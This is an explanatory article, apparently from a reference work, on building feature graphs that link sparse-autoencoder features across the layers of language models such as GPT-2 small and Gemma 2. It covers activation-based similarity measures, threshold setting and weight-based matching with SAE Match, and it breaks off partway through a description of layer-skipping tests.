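# Feature graphs and feature communities across the layers of language models

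## Features, layers and the links between them

A feature graph is a network that shows how the concepts inside a language model relate from one layer to the next. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal state that become active on one recognisable kind of text, such as mentions of lamb or the word "panic". Its edges join similar features in neighbouring layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, build these graphs to follow a concept through a model. They also apply community detection algorithms, which divide a network into densely linked groups, to collect related features from many layers at once.

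### The residual stream

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use often, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

Each layer contains two modules. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens of the text, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token on its own. Neither module replaces the vector. Each computes an output, and the model adds that output to what is already there. The vector for a token is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, write the step across one layer as follows:

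state after layer i ≈ state after layer i − 1 + attention output of layer i + MLP output of layer i

After the last layer the model converts the final state into probabilities for the next token.

In a made-up example where the state has two numbers instead of 768, the state before the layer is (3.0, 4.0). The attention module adds (0.3, −0.2) and the MLP adds (−0.2, 0.1), so the state after the layer is (3.1, 3.9), nearly unchanged. Real modules behave similarly. According to *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a single module's output is typically only a small fraction of the residual stream, and the stream is the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. This is the main reason to expect features in adjacent layers to correspond at all, since a direction that an early layer writes into the stream stays there until a later module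 cancels it.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in a model's state rarely have a readable meaning. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a model represents more concepts than its state has numbers, so the concepts share the space as overlapping directions. To recover those directions, researchers train a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on recorded states of the finished model.

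Encode: f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Decode: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the model's state for one token and f is a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature. W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, zeroes the negative entries; JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each feature; TopK keeps only the K largest. Each entry that remains above zero is the activation of its feature on that token. The vector x̂ is the SAE's approximate reconstruction of x from the few active features.

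Each feature has two directions. Row i of W_enc is the encoder direction, which the SAE uses to detect feature i in the state. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction, which the SAE scales by the feature's activation and adds to the reconstruction. The two directions are related but can differ. Lieberum and colleagues initialize one matrix as the transpose of the other, then let the two diverge during training. The full set of features in one SAE is its dictionary.

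Training minimises a loss with two parts. In Lieberum and colleagues' version it is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between the state and its reconstruction. The second is the number of active features multiplied by a chosen penalty λ. Older SAEs, including the standard ones for GPT-2 small, instead penalise the sum of the activations (the L1 norm).

The invented state (3.1, 3.9) shows how the two terms can conflict. Suppose the dictionary has three features, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the same vectors as encoder directions, no offsets, and a threshold of 4.5. The encoder computes 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98, so only the third feature passes. The reconstruction is 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.988, 3.984), which misses the true state by (0.112, −0.084), a squared error of 0.0196. With λ = 0.05, the loss is 0.0696. The first two features together would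 reconstruct the state exactly, but the penalty for two active features would make the loss 0.10. Training therefore favours the single oblique direction despite its small error. The assumption is that one direction that explains the state by itself is more likely to be a concept.

That leftover part, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error, and it is not negligible in real dictionaries. Joseph Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, reports that his SAEs capture 99.15% of the variance of the state at layer 0 but only 91.12% at layer 10, even though the average number of active features per token rises from about 12 to 54. When he replaced the real state with the reconstruction, GPT-2's prediction loss rose from about 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. A feature graph therefore misses some of what the model represents,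 because a concept that is only in the error has no node and so no edges. Other nodes have no activity to compare, because only 80% of the layer-0 features ever fire and roughly 4,900 never do.

Here, as in most work on feature graphs, "feature" means an entry in an SAE's dictionary. An SAE learns whatever entries lower its training loss, so an entry is not guaranteed to match a unit that the model itself uses. Lieberum and colleagues call the entries "latents" to distinguish them from those units.

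### Automatic labels

A dictionary of 25,000 directions comes without labels. Researchers usually label a feature by running a large amount of text through the model, collecting the passages on which the feature is most active, and asking a language model to describe what they have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, stores such labels. GPT-3.5 wrote the ones for GPT-2 small, and GPT-4o wrote the ones for Gemma 2. Almost every example in the feature-graph literature depends on these labels.

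Feature labels are often wrong. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples from GPT-2 small. It writes features as layer/index, with both counted from zero, so 0/60 is feature 60 of the dictionary at layer 0. That feature is labelled "words related to padding or cushioning", but it fires on the words "pad" and "pads". Feature 0/134 is labelled as a geographical location, but it fires on the letters "ria". Feature 3/7661 is labelled as names followed by a country or position, but it fires on "aur". The team noticed these errors because each feature had a near-identical partner in the next layer whose label did not match. The partner of 3/7661, for example, was 4/19195, labelled "the word 'aur'".

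Links can therefore correct labels. Researchers also use labels to judge whether a link is good, so a wrong label can make a sound link look bad. More generally, Bloom warns that the examples that activate a feature most strongly can give a misleading picture of it. A label based on those examples may not describe what the feature does at ordinary activation strengths.

### Why the layers do not connect by themselves

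Developers train one SAE per layer, each on its own recordings and from its own random starting point. This procedure doesn't tie feature 500 at layer 3 to feature 500 at layer 4. The order of entries within a dictionary is also arbitrary, because swapping entries 500 and 501 in both matrices, along with their offsets and thresholds, changes neither the reconstructions nor the loss. In GPT-2 small, the feature for the word "panic" is number 20272 at layer 2, and its counterpart at layer 5 is number 21017.

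In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) worked from the assumption that two layers contain much the same features in a different order. When they compared the SAEs of neighbouring layers in Gemma 2 entry by entry in their original order, the weights differed greatly across all the SAE parameters. The difference shrank when they reordered the entries to pair similar ones.

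The assumption that features match one to one across layers is convenient but too strong, and Balagansky and colleagues concede that some features do not match this way. One layer's dictionary may have a single entry for a concept that the next layer's dictionary splits into several or lacks altogether. A method that links layers therefore has to allow a feature to have many matches or none.

The problem remains despite early attempts to solve it. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes the large public collections for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 as sets of separate subspaces, each still specific to one layer.

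### What a feature graph contains

Balcells and colleagues proposed a graph in which every feature of every layer is a node. An edge can connect any two features in adjacent layers, but no other pair, and its weight measures how similar the two features are. In a drawing, each layer is a row, with the first at the bottom. The feature at the lower end of an edge is the upstream feature, and the one at the upper end is the downstream feature.

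For GPT-2 small, this gives 12 × 24,576 = 294,912 nodes and 11 × 24,576² (about 6.6 billion) possible edges. Nearly all edges have weights close to zero. Researchers discard the weak ones and draw only a small part of the rest, such as the edges between features active on a single prompt.

Similarity between two features can be measured from their activations (whether they fire on the same tokens) or from their weights (whether their directions agree). In the invented example, both measures would link the layers. The state before the layer was (3.0, 4.0), which is 5 × (0.6, 0.8), so an SAE for the earlier layer with a feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) would give it an activation of 5.0. The later SAE gives its own feature in that direction an activation of 4.98. If the same holds across many texts, an edge between the two features is justified, even if their index numbers differ. The edge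 shows only that the features are similar. Determining whether the earlier feature causes the later one requires an intervention.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, use feature graphs to answer "Where did this feature come from?" and "Where does this feature go?". They prefer to match features backwards, from later to earlier layers, because this better exposes features that a layer has created or changed. Balcells and colleagues also ask which features belong together. They noted that researchers had already grouped the features of one SAE "horizontally", by similarity within a layer, but that the "vertical" connections between layers were missing.

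### Where the approach came from

Researchers were discussing the idea before anyone carried it out at scale. When Bloom released his GPT-2 dictionaries in early 2024, he suggested that readers study which features fire together, within a layer or between layers. He also suggested finding automatic ways to spot redundant features in neighbouring SAEs, since 12 dictionaries of 25,000 features each are, as he remarked, a lot of features.

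Two teams published answers in October 2024. One team was Daniel Balcells, Benjamin Lerner, Michael Oesterle and Ediz Ucar, who worked under Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in the summer round of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). They measured which features fire together over 10 million tokens and built the graph described above. Their summary post, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, presents the graph as a method that takes little compute to estimate, for example, how many of a layer's features are new and how many it has only passed on. Samuel Marks and colleagues had earlier computed causal links between the features active on a given prompt. The SPAR team's graph does not provide that causal evidence, but it covers the whole dictionary and does not depend on one prompt.

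The other team, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, developed SAE Match, which requires no text. It compares the weights of two SAEs and finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total difference. In 2025, Laptev, with Balagansky, Gavrilov and Yaroslav Aksenov, extended this work by letting several features share a match and by including the attention and MLP outputs inside each layer. Because each layer then has several dictionaries, the middle term in the notation shows which one a feature belongs to. For example, 24/res/14548 is feature 14548 of the residual-stream dictionary at layer 24.

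### The models and dictionaries in use

Training a full set of SAEs takes a lot of computation. Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, using over 20% as much computation as it took to train GPT-3. Researchers therefore mostly use SAEs that others have released, and most of the results on feature graphs come from two pairs of model and dictionary.

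| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | Bloom's set | Gemma Scope |
| Layers | 12 | 26 |
| Numbers in the state | 768 | 2,304 |
| Features per dictionary | 24,576 | 16,384 ("16k") |
| Where the dictionary reads | Residual stream on entry to the layer | Residual stream after the layer's MLP; also attention and MLP outputs |
| Penalty in training | Sum of activations | Number of active features |
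| Labels | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |

The row on where a dictionary reads affects how to interpret edges between layers. Bloom's SAEs read the state before each layer runs, as Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page confirms for the first of them, and Gemma Scope's residual SAEs read it afterwards. An edge from layer 4 to layer 5 therefore spans the modules of layer 4 in GPT-2 and those of layer 5 in Gemma. GPT-2's layer-0 features also come before any attention, so they can depend on the token and its position but not on the surrounding words. This makes any layer-0 label that describes a context suspect.

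Researchers have been slower to use other public dictionaries for this work. Balagansky and colleagues tried their method on Llama Scope, a collection for Llama 3.1 8B, as did Laptev and colleagues, though Laptev's team had no labels for it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) then released SAEs for every layer of the newer Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in *Gemma Scope 2*. Droste and colleagues have used these SAEs to link features across layers. They took 16k dictionaries at layers 21 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B, and trained their own dictionaries of 33,024 features for layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, a small research model. Each link joins three features instead of two, connecting an earlier residual feature and an MLP feature to a later residual feature. The links cover only one step between layers in each model, far short of a graph of all layers with communities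 in it.

The older sets also remain in use. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), which studies how features act together, includes Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries alongside Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope. Most of the detailed evidence on feature graphs, and nearly all of it on communities, comes from GPT-2 small. That model has 12 layers, compared with 26 in Gemma 2 2B, so a concept has much less room to develop.

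## Similarity measured from activations

Researchers compare features by their activations by running text through the model and counting how often the features fire together. Balcells and colleagues scored every pair of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small this way, using four measures: Pearson correlation, Jaccard similarity, necessity and sufficiency.

Firing patterns carry information that decoder directions lack. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two features can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, even when both SAEs reconstruct the state exactly.

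### The four measures

Jaccard, necessity and sufficiency need only an on/off value for each feature on each token. Let n_u be the number of tokens on which the upstream feature is active, n_d the number on which the downstream feature is active, and n_ud the number on which both are. Then

Jaccard = n_ud / (n_u + n_d − n_ud)

Necessity = n_ud / n_d

Sufficiency = n_ud / n_u

Jaccard similarity is the share of tokens on which both features fire, out of those on which at least one does. Necessity is the share of the downstream feature's active tokens on which the upstream feature fires too, and sufficiency is the share of the upstream feature's active tokens on which the downstream feature fires too. The names come from logic. If necessity is 1, the downstream feature never fires without the upstream one, so upstream activity is a necessary condition in the sample.

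Pearson correlation uses the strengths of the activations as well. If x and y are the two features' activations on a token, and the sums run over all N tokens,

r = (N Σxy − Σx Σy) / √[(N Σx² − (Σx)²) (N Σy² − (Σy)²)]

The Pearson correlation r is 1 when one feature's activation is an increasing linear function of the other's, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Multiplying a feature's activations by a positive constant leaves r unchanged, which is useful because activation scales differ widely between features. The same formula applied to on/off values instead of activation strengths gives the phi coefficient.

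### One pair of features, four scores

Take 1,000,000 tokens of text. The upstream feature fires on 1,000 of them, the downstream feature on 400, and both on 380.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 380 / (1,000 + 400 − 380) | 0.37 |
| Sufficiency | 380 / 1,000 | 0.38 |
| Necessity | 380 / 400 | 0.95 |
| Pearson on the on/off values | (1,000,000 × 380 − 1,000 × 400) / √(1,000 × 999,000 × 400 × 999,600) | 0.60 |

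The scores differ because the two features fire at different rates. The downstream feature is active on only 400 tokens, so it can't cover more than 400 of the upstream feature's 1,000. Even if it fired only on tokens where the upstream feature also fired, sufficiency and Jaccard would reach only 0.40 and Pearson 0.63, while necessity would reach 1. All four scores are close to these maximums. The downstream feature therefore sits almost entirely inside the broader upstream one, even though their Jaccard score is only 0.37.

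For on/off data, necessity and sufficiency determine Jaccard exactly, since 1/Jaccard = 1/necessity + 1/sufficiency − 1, and Jaccard can never exceed the smaller of the two. For features that fire rarely, Pearson is close to the square root of necessity times sufficiency, which here is √(0.95 × 0.38) = 0.60. Jaccard and Pearson are symmetric, so they don't show which feature is broader. If the upstream feature had 400 active tokens and the downstream feature had 1,000, with the same overlap, Jaccard and Pearson would stay the same, but necessity and sufficiency would swap values.

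Pearson correlation computed on real activation strengths can differ greatly from the on/off scores. Suppose two features both fire at strength 10 on the same 100 tokens, and the upstream feature also fires at strength 2.5 on 400 other tokens. Jaccard and sufficiency are both 0.20, but Pearson is about 0.89, because the squares and products in its formula give most of the weight to the strong tokens. Pearson can also be lower than the on/off scores. If two features fire on exactly the same four tokens, one with strengths 10, 3, 3, 3 and the other with 3, 3, 3, 10, all three on/off scores are 1 and Pearson is only about 0.61. A high Pearson score therefore mostly reflects agreement on strong examples, which are also the examples that automatic labels describe.

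### What the scores miss

A feature can have a low score even when the later dictionary contains something corresponding to it. Suvorikova and colleagues calculate that when one dictionary has a single feature and the other divides its tokens among several, each part's correlation with the original equals the square root of its share of the original's energy (the sum of its squared activations). A feature split into four equal parts scores 0.5 with each of them. A part would need about 90% of the energy to score 0.95.

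Their result applies to two dictionaries trained at the same place in a model. The derivation depends only on activations, so it should also apply to adjacent layers. It uses an uncentred correlation, Σxy / √(Σx² Σy²), which does not subtract each feature's average activation. This makes little difference for sparse features, whose average activation is close to zero. In the worked example, the uncentred score is 0.6008 and the centred score is 0.6006.

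High scores can also mislead, especially for necessity. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) study "activation coverage", which is the same formula as necessity applied to a "parent" and a "child" feature from one dictionary instead of an upstream and a downstream feature. One parent fires on 20% of the test tokens and has no meaning they could identify, yet it perfectly covers most of the less frequent features they could interpret. Another parent responds to time words such as "today" and "morning", but it also perfectly covers a feature for political words such as "Republican" because it is weakly active on those tokens. The researchers conclude that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relation. Necessity between layers has the same weakness, so a high value means more when the upstream feature is rare.

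The usual correction is to compare the number of shared tokens with the number expected by chance. In the worked example the expected number is 1,000 × 400 / 1,000,000 = 0.4, so 380 shared tokens is 950 times the chance rate. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of that ratio. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) uses PMI to link features across layers in Geneformer, a model of single-cell biology. Between 97.4% and 99.8% of features had at least one link with a PMI above 3, although decoder directions in different layers had almost nothing in common. This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the threshold is easy to pass. At the frequencies in the worked example, where the rarer feature fires on 400 tokens, a pair would need only four shared tokens if the logarithm is base 2, or nine if it is natural.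 Each feature also has thousands of chances to find such a partner. PMI is good at detecting that two features are not independent, but it is a poor guide to whether they represent the same thing.

All four measures can barely detect suppression. If one feature always switched another off, the two would never fire together, but most unrelated features never fire together either. With the frequencies in the example, the lowest possible on/off correlation is −0.0006, far too small to distinguish from zero in practice. The measures also compare activity only on the same token. Attention moves information between tokens, so an upstream feature that fires on "New" might contribute to a downstream feature that fires on "York", yet the pair would score zero.

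### Other measures on the same counts

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) compared five measures of how similarly features fire, using a 16k dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Two were Jaccard and phi. The third was the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of samples on which both features fire or neither does. The fourth was the Dice coefficient, 2n_ud / (n_u + n_d). The fifth was the overlap coefficient, which divides the shared count by the smaller of the two features' counts. *Constructing Social Networks From Binary Data* (2018) shows that the overlap coefficient is the larger of two conditional probabilities, which correspond here to necessity and sufficiency.

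Dice is also the F1 score familiar from machine learning. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use F1 to define when an SAE has recovered a true underlying feature. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses mutual information, which measures how much the on/off state of one feature reveals about the other, and divides it by the geometric mean of the two features' entropies so that common and rare features can be compared. Here is how these measures score the worked pair, and how they score a pair with the same frequencies that never fires together:

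| Measure | 380 shared tokens | No shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | 0.9994 | 0.9986 |
| Overlap | 0.95 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.60 | −0.0006 |
| Dice, or F1 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

Simple matching is useless for this purpose because nearly all of the agreement comes from tokens on which neither feature is active. The other measures separate the two pairs easily but would need different cutoffs.

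Li and colleagues found that phi did best, judged by how well groups of co-firing features matched groups with similar decoder directions. They counted two features as firing together if both fired anywhere within the same block of 256 tokens. This method detects features that share a topic, and would also detect a pair like "New" and "York", but it can't show that two features respond to the same word. Balcells and colleagues looked at downstream features with exactly two strong upstream neighbours and judged by hand that necessity and sufficiency gave links that were easier to interpret than those from Pearson or Jaccard. Neither team had an independent record of which links between layers are correct. Pearson seems better for finding near-duplicates, and the two directional measures, necessity and sufficiency, for finding cases where one feature contains another.

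### From text to a feature graph

The calculation is simple for one pair and awkward for billions. Balcells and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They run 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through GPT-2 small in batches of 32 sequences of 128 tokens.
2. They encode the residual stream at each layer with that layer's SAE.
3. For Jaccard, necessity and sufficiency, they count a feature as active on a token if its activation is at least 20% of that feature's own maximum. Pearson uses the activations as they are.
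4. For each pair of adjacent layers they update running totals after every batch (counts for the on/off measures, and sums and sums of squares for Pearson), then discard the activations.
5. After the last batch they turn the totals into scores.
6. They set every score below 0.1 to zero.

Running totals avoid storing about 3 trillion activations, one for each of the roughly 300,000 features on each of the 10 million tokens. The formulas use only a few totals for each feature and one for each pair, such as Σxy or the number of shared tokens. The output is still large, at about 100 GB for four measures on more than 6 billion possible edges. Laptev and colleagues cite the amount of data that correlations require as a reason for comparing decoder weights instead.

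The 20% rule scales the cutoff to each feature's maximum activation. These maximums vary so widely that a fixed cutoff might exclude one feature altogether and count another as active almost everywhere. Li and colleagues did use a fixed cutoff, an activation above 1, but within a single dictionary. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) recommends a minimum activation because a small one usually means that the state points only weakly along the feature's encoder direction, so the feature has probably not detected anything. The 20% rule would also remove some spurious parents like the time-word feature, if their weak activations fall below 20% of the maximum.

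However, the cutoff depends on the single most extreme token in the sample. Balcells and colleagues used a sample of 17.5 million tokens. For example, a feature might usually fire at strength 4 and have a maximum of 15. Its cutoff is then 3, so it counts as on for the tokens where it usually fires. If a larger sample contains one token at strength 25, the cutoff rises to 5 and the feature counts as off for those same tokens, although the feature itself hasn't changed. Pearson correlation avoids this problem, which is one reason to be careful when comparing its scores with those of the on/off measures.

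The 0.1 cutoff likewise has a different meaning for each measure. If the next dictionary splits a feature into 20 equally frequent and equally strong parts, each part has a Pearson score of about 0.22 with the original and a necessity of 1, so the cutoff keeps the edges based on those measures. Jaccard and sufficiency are 0.05, so it removes the edges based on them. Two graphs built from the same activations with the same cutoff can therefore differ in whether the feature has any successors.

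### Rare features and small samples

Most features fire on very few tokens, and most pairs of features almost never fire together. To see how much text they needed, Balcells and colleagues counted the pairs that fired together on ten or fewer tokens in samples of 500,000 to 20 million tokens. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs met that criterion in a sample of 2 million tokens, and 86% did in a sample of 10 million.

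Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations resting on fewer than about ten shared tokens may be spurious. Sharing more than ten tokens isn't evidence of a link on its own either. Two unrelated features that each fire on one token in a thousand will fire together about ten times in 10 million tokens by chance. Their Jaccard score would be about 0.0005, so the 0.1 cutoff would remove the edge between them. The cutoff is less effective for very rare features. If two features each fire on five tokens and share one, their Jaccard score is 1/9, or about 0.11, and the edge stays.

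The same score can rest on very different amounts of evidence. A necessity of 0.95 from 380 of 400 tokens has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.92 to 0.97. From 19 of 20 tokens, the interval is about 0.75 to nearly 1. Both intervals are calculated as if the tokens were independent observations, which they aren't. If 15 of the 20 came from one article that repeats a phrase, the sample is closer to six observations than to 20.

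Suvorikova and colleagues deal with this by using the document, not the token, as the unit of sampling. They average the activation statistics within each document, then resample whole documents to see how much their comparisons change. Their method is for a full matching of two dictionaries, but the principle applies equally to a single edge. As a simpler safeguard, Droste and colleagues drop candidate links that fall below a minimum number of activations and joint activations. They also subtract what each feature predicts separately before ranking a combination, so that features don't rank highly just because they are common.

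Rare features can also seem to have no match when a good one exists. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a new type of SAE with ordinary ones and calls a feature novel if its best Jaccard score against the reference features is below 0.1. According to its appendix, the count of novel features is partly inflated because random sets of a few tokens routinely score below that threshold. The same problem affects features that seem to have no neighbour in a feature graph.

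To check whether 10 million tokens were enough, Balcells and colleagues recomputed the Pearson matrix with 100 million. The mean absolute difference between the two matrices was 0.00019, and their entries with no joint activity overlapped by 97.7%. They concluded that the smaller sample was enough.

The average is weaker support than it seems, because almost all of its entries are for pairs of unrelated features. For such a pair, random sampling alone shifts a correlation over 10 million tokens by about 1/√10,000,000, or 0.0003. The reported difference is about that size, so it could come almost entirely from pairs that would not be connected in a feature graph.

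An average difference of 0.00019 is also compatible with large errors in the pairs that matter. One layer pair has 604 million entries. At the 86% figure for layers 4 and 5, at least 85 million of them have some joint activity, and their differences would add up to about 16,000. If all of that fell on strong links, 160,000 of them could shift by 0.1 each, which is six or seven for every feature in the layer. Nothing suggests that the errors are this concentrated, and links between common features are probably stable, but the average doesn't exclude large errors in links between rare features. A better check would report the differences only for pairs above 0.1, or above whatever threshold the later analysis uses, and would separate them by the number of shared tokens.

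### Setting the 0.95 threshold

To say that a feature has passed unchanged into the next layer, researchers need a score above which two features count as equivalent. Balcells and colleagues set this threshold for Pearson correlation using a binary search guided by human judgement. The program starts at 0.5 and shows the experimenter random pairs of features with scores near that value, along with their GPT-3.5 labels. The experimenter decides whether the two features in each pair seem to mean the same thing. If they don't, the threshold goes up, and if they do, it goes down. The search stops once the remaining range is narrow, which happened at about 0.95.

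If each step halves the range, the search visits 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and then about 0.97, so the published value depends on roughly five decisions. The procedure as described has no second judge and no fixed number of pairs per step. A binary search also can't correct an earlier mistake, because each answer permanently rules out half of the remaining range.

The judge relies on labels, which are unreliable. Suppose that features become equivalent at 0.80 and that each label is correct 80% of the time, independently of the other. At 0.875 the judge should accept the pair, but both labels are correct only 64% of the time. If a wrong label always makes the pair look different, a decision based on one pair is wrong 36% of the time, and after such an error the threshold can never fall below 0.875. Judging several pairs at each step would help only if the judge allowed for bad labels instead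 of requiring every pair to agree.

The label pairs that Balcells and colleagues list show how hard the task is. Features 10/14867 and 11/8681 have a Pearson score of 0.976, but the first is labelled as people's proper names and the second as the name "Don" in various contexts. A judge could call these a broad feature and a narrow one, or two descriptions of the same feature. In another pair, with a sufficiency of 0.961, "mentions of geographic locations" leads to "phrases related to states or conditions". The word "state" might explain both labels, but checking this would require the activating text. By contrast, two features with a Jaccard score of only 0.486 have almost the same label, about words related to seriousness and urgency.

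Errors of this kind probably push the threshold up more than down. Two descriptions of the same feature can easily differ, but two unrelated features seldom get the same specific label by accident. Vague labels such as "technology-related terms" push the threshold down because they make different features look alike. If the upward effect is larger, 0.95 is too strict, and a graph that uses it will undercount the features that pass through a layer and overcount those that appear or vanish. The 0.95 threshold also applies only to Pearson correlation. For on/off data, it would require necessity and sufficiency to average about 0.95, and the pair in the worked example fails because its sufficiency is 0.38.

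A threshold can also come from the data. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which matches features extracted from social media posts, shuffles each feature's activations across posts and recomputes the best matches many times. The shuffled scores show what chance would produce. This method doesn't need labels, but it tests only whether two features are associated more than chance predicts. In the worked example, chance predicts less than one shared token, so almost any real association would pass, including many between features that merely share a topic. Other cutoffs are conventions. For example, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) treats features of vision models as potentially redundant when their Jaccard score exceeds 0.5.

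More judgements would at least show how noisy the ratings are. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) had a language model caption both features in each of 100 matched pairs, then rate the captions as similar, maybe similar or different. They ran the evaluation five times because the ratings fluctuated. Their own method compares the contexts in which features fire, without requiring the same tokens. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, 68.2% of its matches were rated similar (90% confidence interval ±1.9 points). The narrow interval shows how consistent the ratings are, but not how many of the remaining 32% are bad matches and how many are good matches with a bad caption.

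## Similarity measured from weights

Methods that compare weights need no text, so researchers call them data-free. For two dictionaries of 16,384 features each, a single matrix multiplication gives all 268 million similarity scores. These methods depend on an extra assumption about the model, and their scores don't measure when either feature fires.

### Cosine between decoder directions

Let d_i be the decoder direction of an upstream feature and d_j that of a downstream feature. Their cosine similarity is

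cos(d_i, d_j) = (d_i · d_j) / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖)

The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. When every decoder direction has length 1, the cosine is the dot product. In the earlier example with a two-number state, the state pointed along (0.6, 0.8) before the layer and along roughly (0.62, 0.78) after it. If the two SAEs learned those directions, their features would have a cosine of 0.9996.

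This comparison assumes that the same vector means the same thing in neighbouring layers. The running sum in the residual stream makes this plausible, but a model could still move a concept to a different direction between layers. The comparison also requires vectors of the same size, but some dictionaries use different sizes. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs take a vector of 2,048 numbers from inside the attention module, while the residual stream has 2,304. Laptev and colleagues therefore had to train their own SAEs on the attention output to include attention in their graphs.

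The size of the state also affects how high a cosine must be to be meaningful. Cosines between random directions in n dimensions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.036 for GPT-2 small and 0.021 for Gemma 2 2B. The best match for a random direction in a whole dictionary would have a cosine of about 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.08 in Gemma. Real decoder directions aren't random, so these figures are only a rough minimum for a meaningful score.

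### SAE Match

In SAE Match, Balagansky and colleagues look for the permutation P that minimises the total squared distance between the decoder directions it pairs from dictionaries A and B:

Σ_i ‖d_i^A − d_P(i)^B‖²

Each term expands to ‖d_i^A‖² + ‖d_P(i)^B‖² − 2 d_i^A · d_P(i)^B. Reordering doesn't change the sum of the squared lengths, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the sum of the dot products. This is a linear assignment problem, and standard algorithms find the best pairing without trying every permutation.

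The full method also compares encoder directions and offsets. Between layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2, decoder directions alone worked about as well as the full method, while encoder directions alone worked poorly.

Gemma Scope's SAEs also learn a threshold θ for each feature, and decoder directions of length 1 contain no information about it. Balagansky and colleagues add this information by "folding" the threshold into the weights. They divide the feature's encoder direction and offset by θ, multiply its decoder direction by θ, and set the new threshold to 1. The SAE's output stays the same. In the earlier example, the feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) had a threshold of 4.5 and an activation of 4.98. After folding, its activation is 1.107 and its decoder direction is (2.7, 3.6), so its contribution is still (2.988, 3.984).

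Folding accounts for differences in scale between layers. The model's states grow longer with depth, and the learned thresholds grow with them. A folded decoder direction is as long as the smallest contribution its feature makes when it fires, so the distance between two folded directions reflects the actual size of the states. Folding also changes what the assignment maximises, from the sum of the cosines to the sum of θ_i θ_P(i) cos(d_i, d_P(i)). Features with high thresholds therefore count for more, and the assignment tends to pair them with each other.

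Folding may matter less than its inventors suggest. They report that it produced more pairs with matching labels and a lower squared distance between folded weights. The second result is weak evidence, since folded matching minimises that distance. When Laptev and colleagues repeated the comparison between layers 14 and 15, folding had almost no effect on which permutation they found, unless they included the encoder offsets. Folding was useful mainly for rescaling activations passed from one dictionary to the other.

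### Results on Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues judged the matches by having GPT-4o mini compare the Neuronpedia labels of paired features and rate them as "same", "possibly the same" or "different". Each experiment used about 1,600 ratings, from 100 paths that each ran through 16 layers. Hardly any pairs in the first layers were rated "same", and the number began to rise after layer 10.

Bad labels could explain part of the early failure. The probability that paired features fired together was also low in the early layers, but it didn't fall to zero. Differences between the dictionaries are another possible explanation. The average number of active features per token is 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68 in layers 0 to 5, then stays between 69 and 83 from layer 6 to layer 24. An SAE that uses 59 features to describe a state can't correspond one to one with an SAE that uses 125. When the team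 chose dictionaries with more similar counts, the matched features reconstructed the next state much better, so some of the apparent change between early layers comes from the choice of SAEs.

Squared distance helped separate good pairs from bad ones. Between layers 19 and 20, pairs with a small distance had similar meanings, while those with a large distance were leftover features, paired only because the assignment had to match every feature. The typical distance differs between pairs of layers because the scale of the weights does, so a single cutoff won't work for the whole model.

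### Skipping a layer

If matched features are really equivalent, it should be possible to leave out a layer and translate the features across the gap. Balagansky and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. They encode the state after layer t with that layer's SAE.
2. They reorder the activations according to the permutation, so that each one moves to its partner in the dictionary for layer t + 1.
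3. They decode with the SAE for layer t + 1 and use the result as the state after that layer, which never runs.

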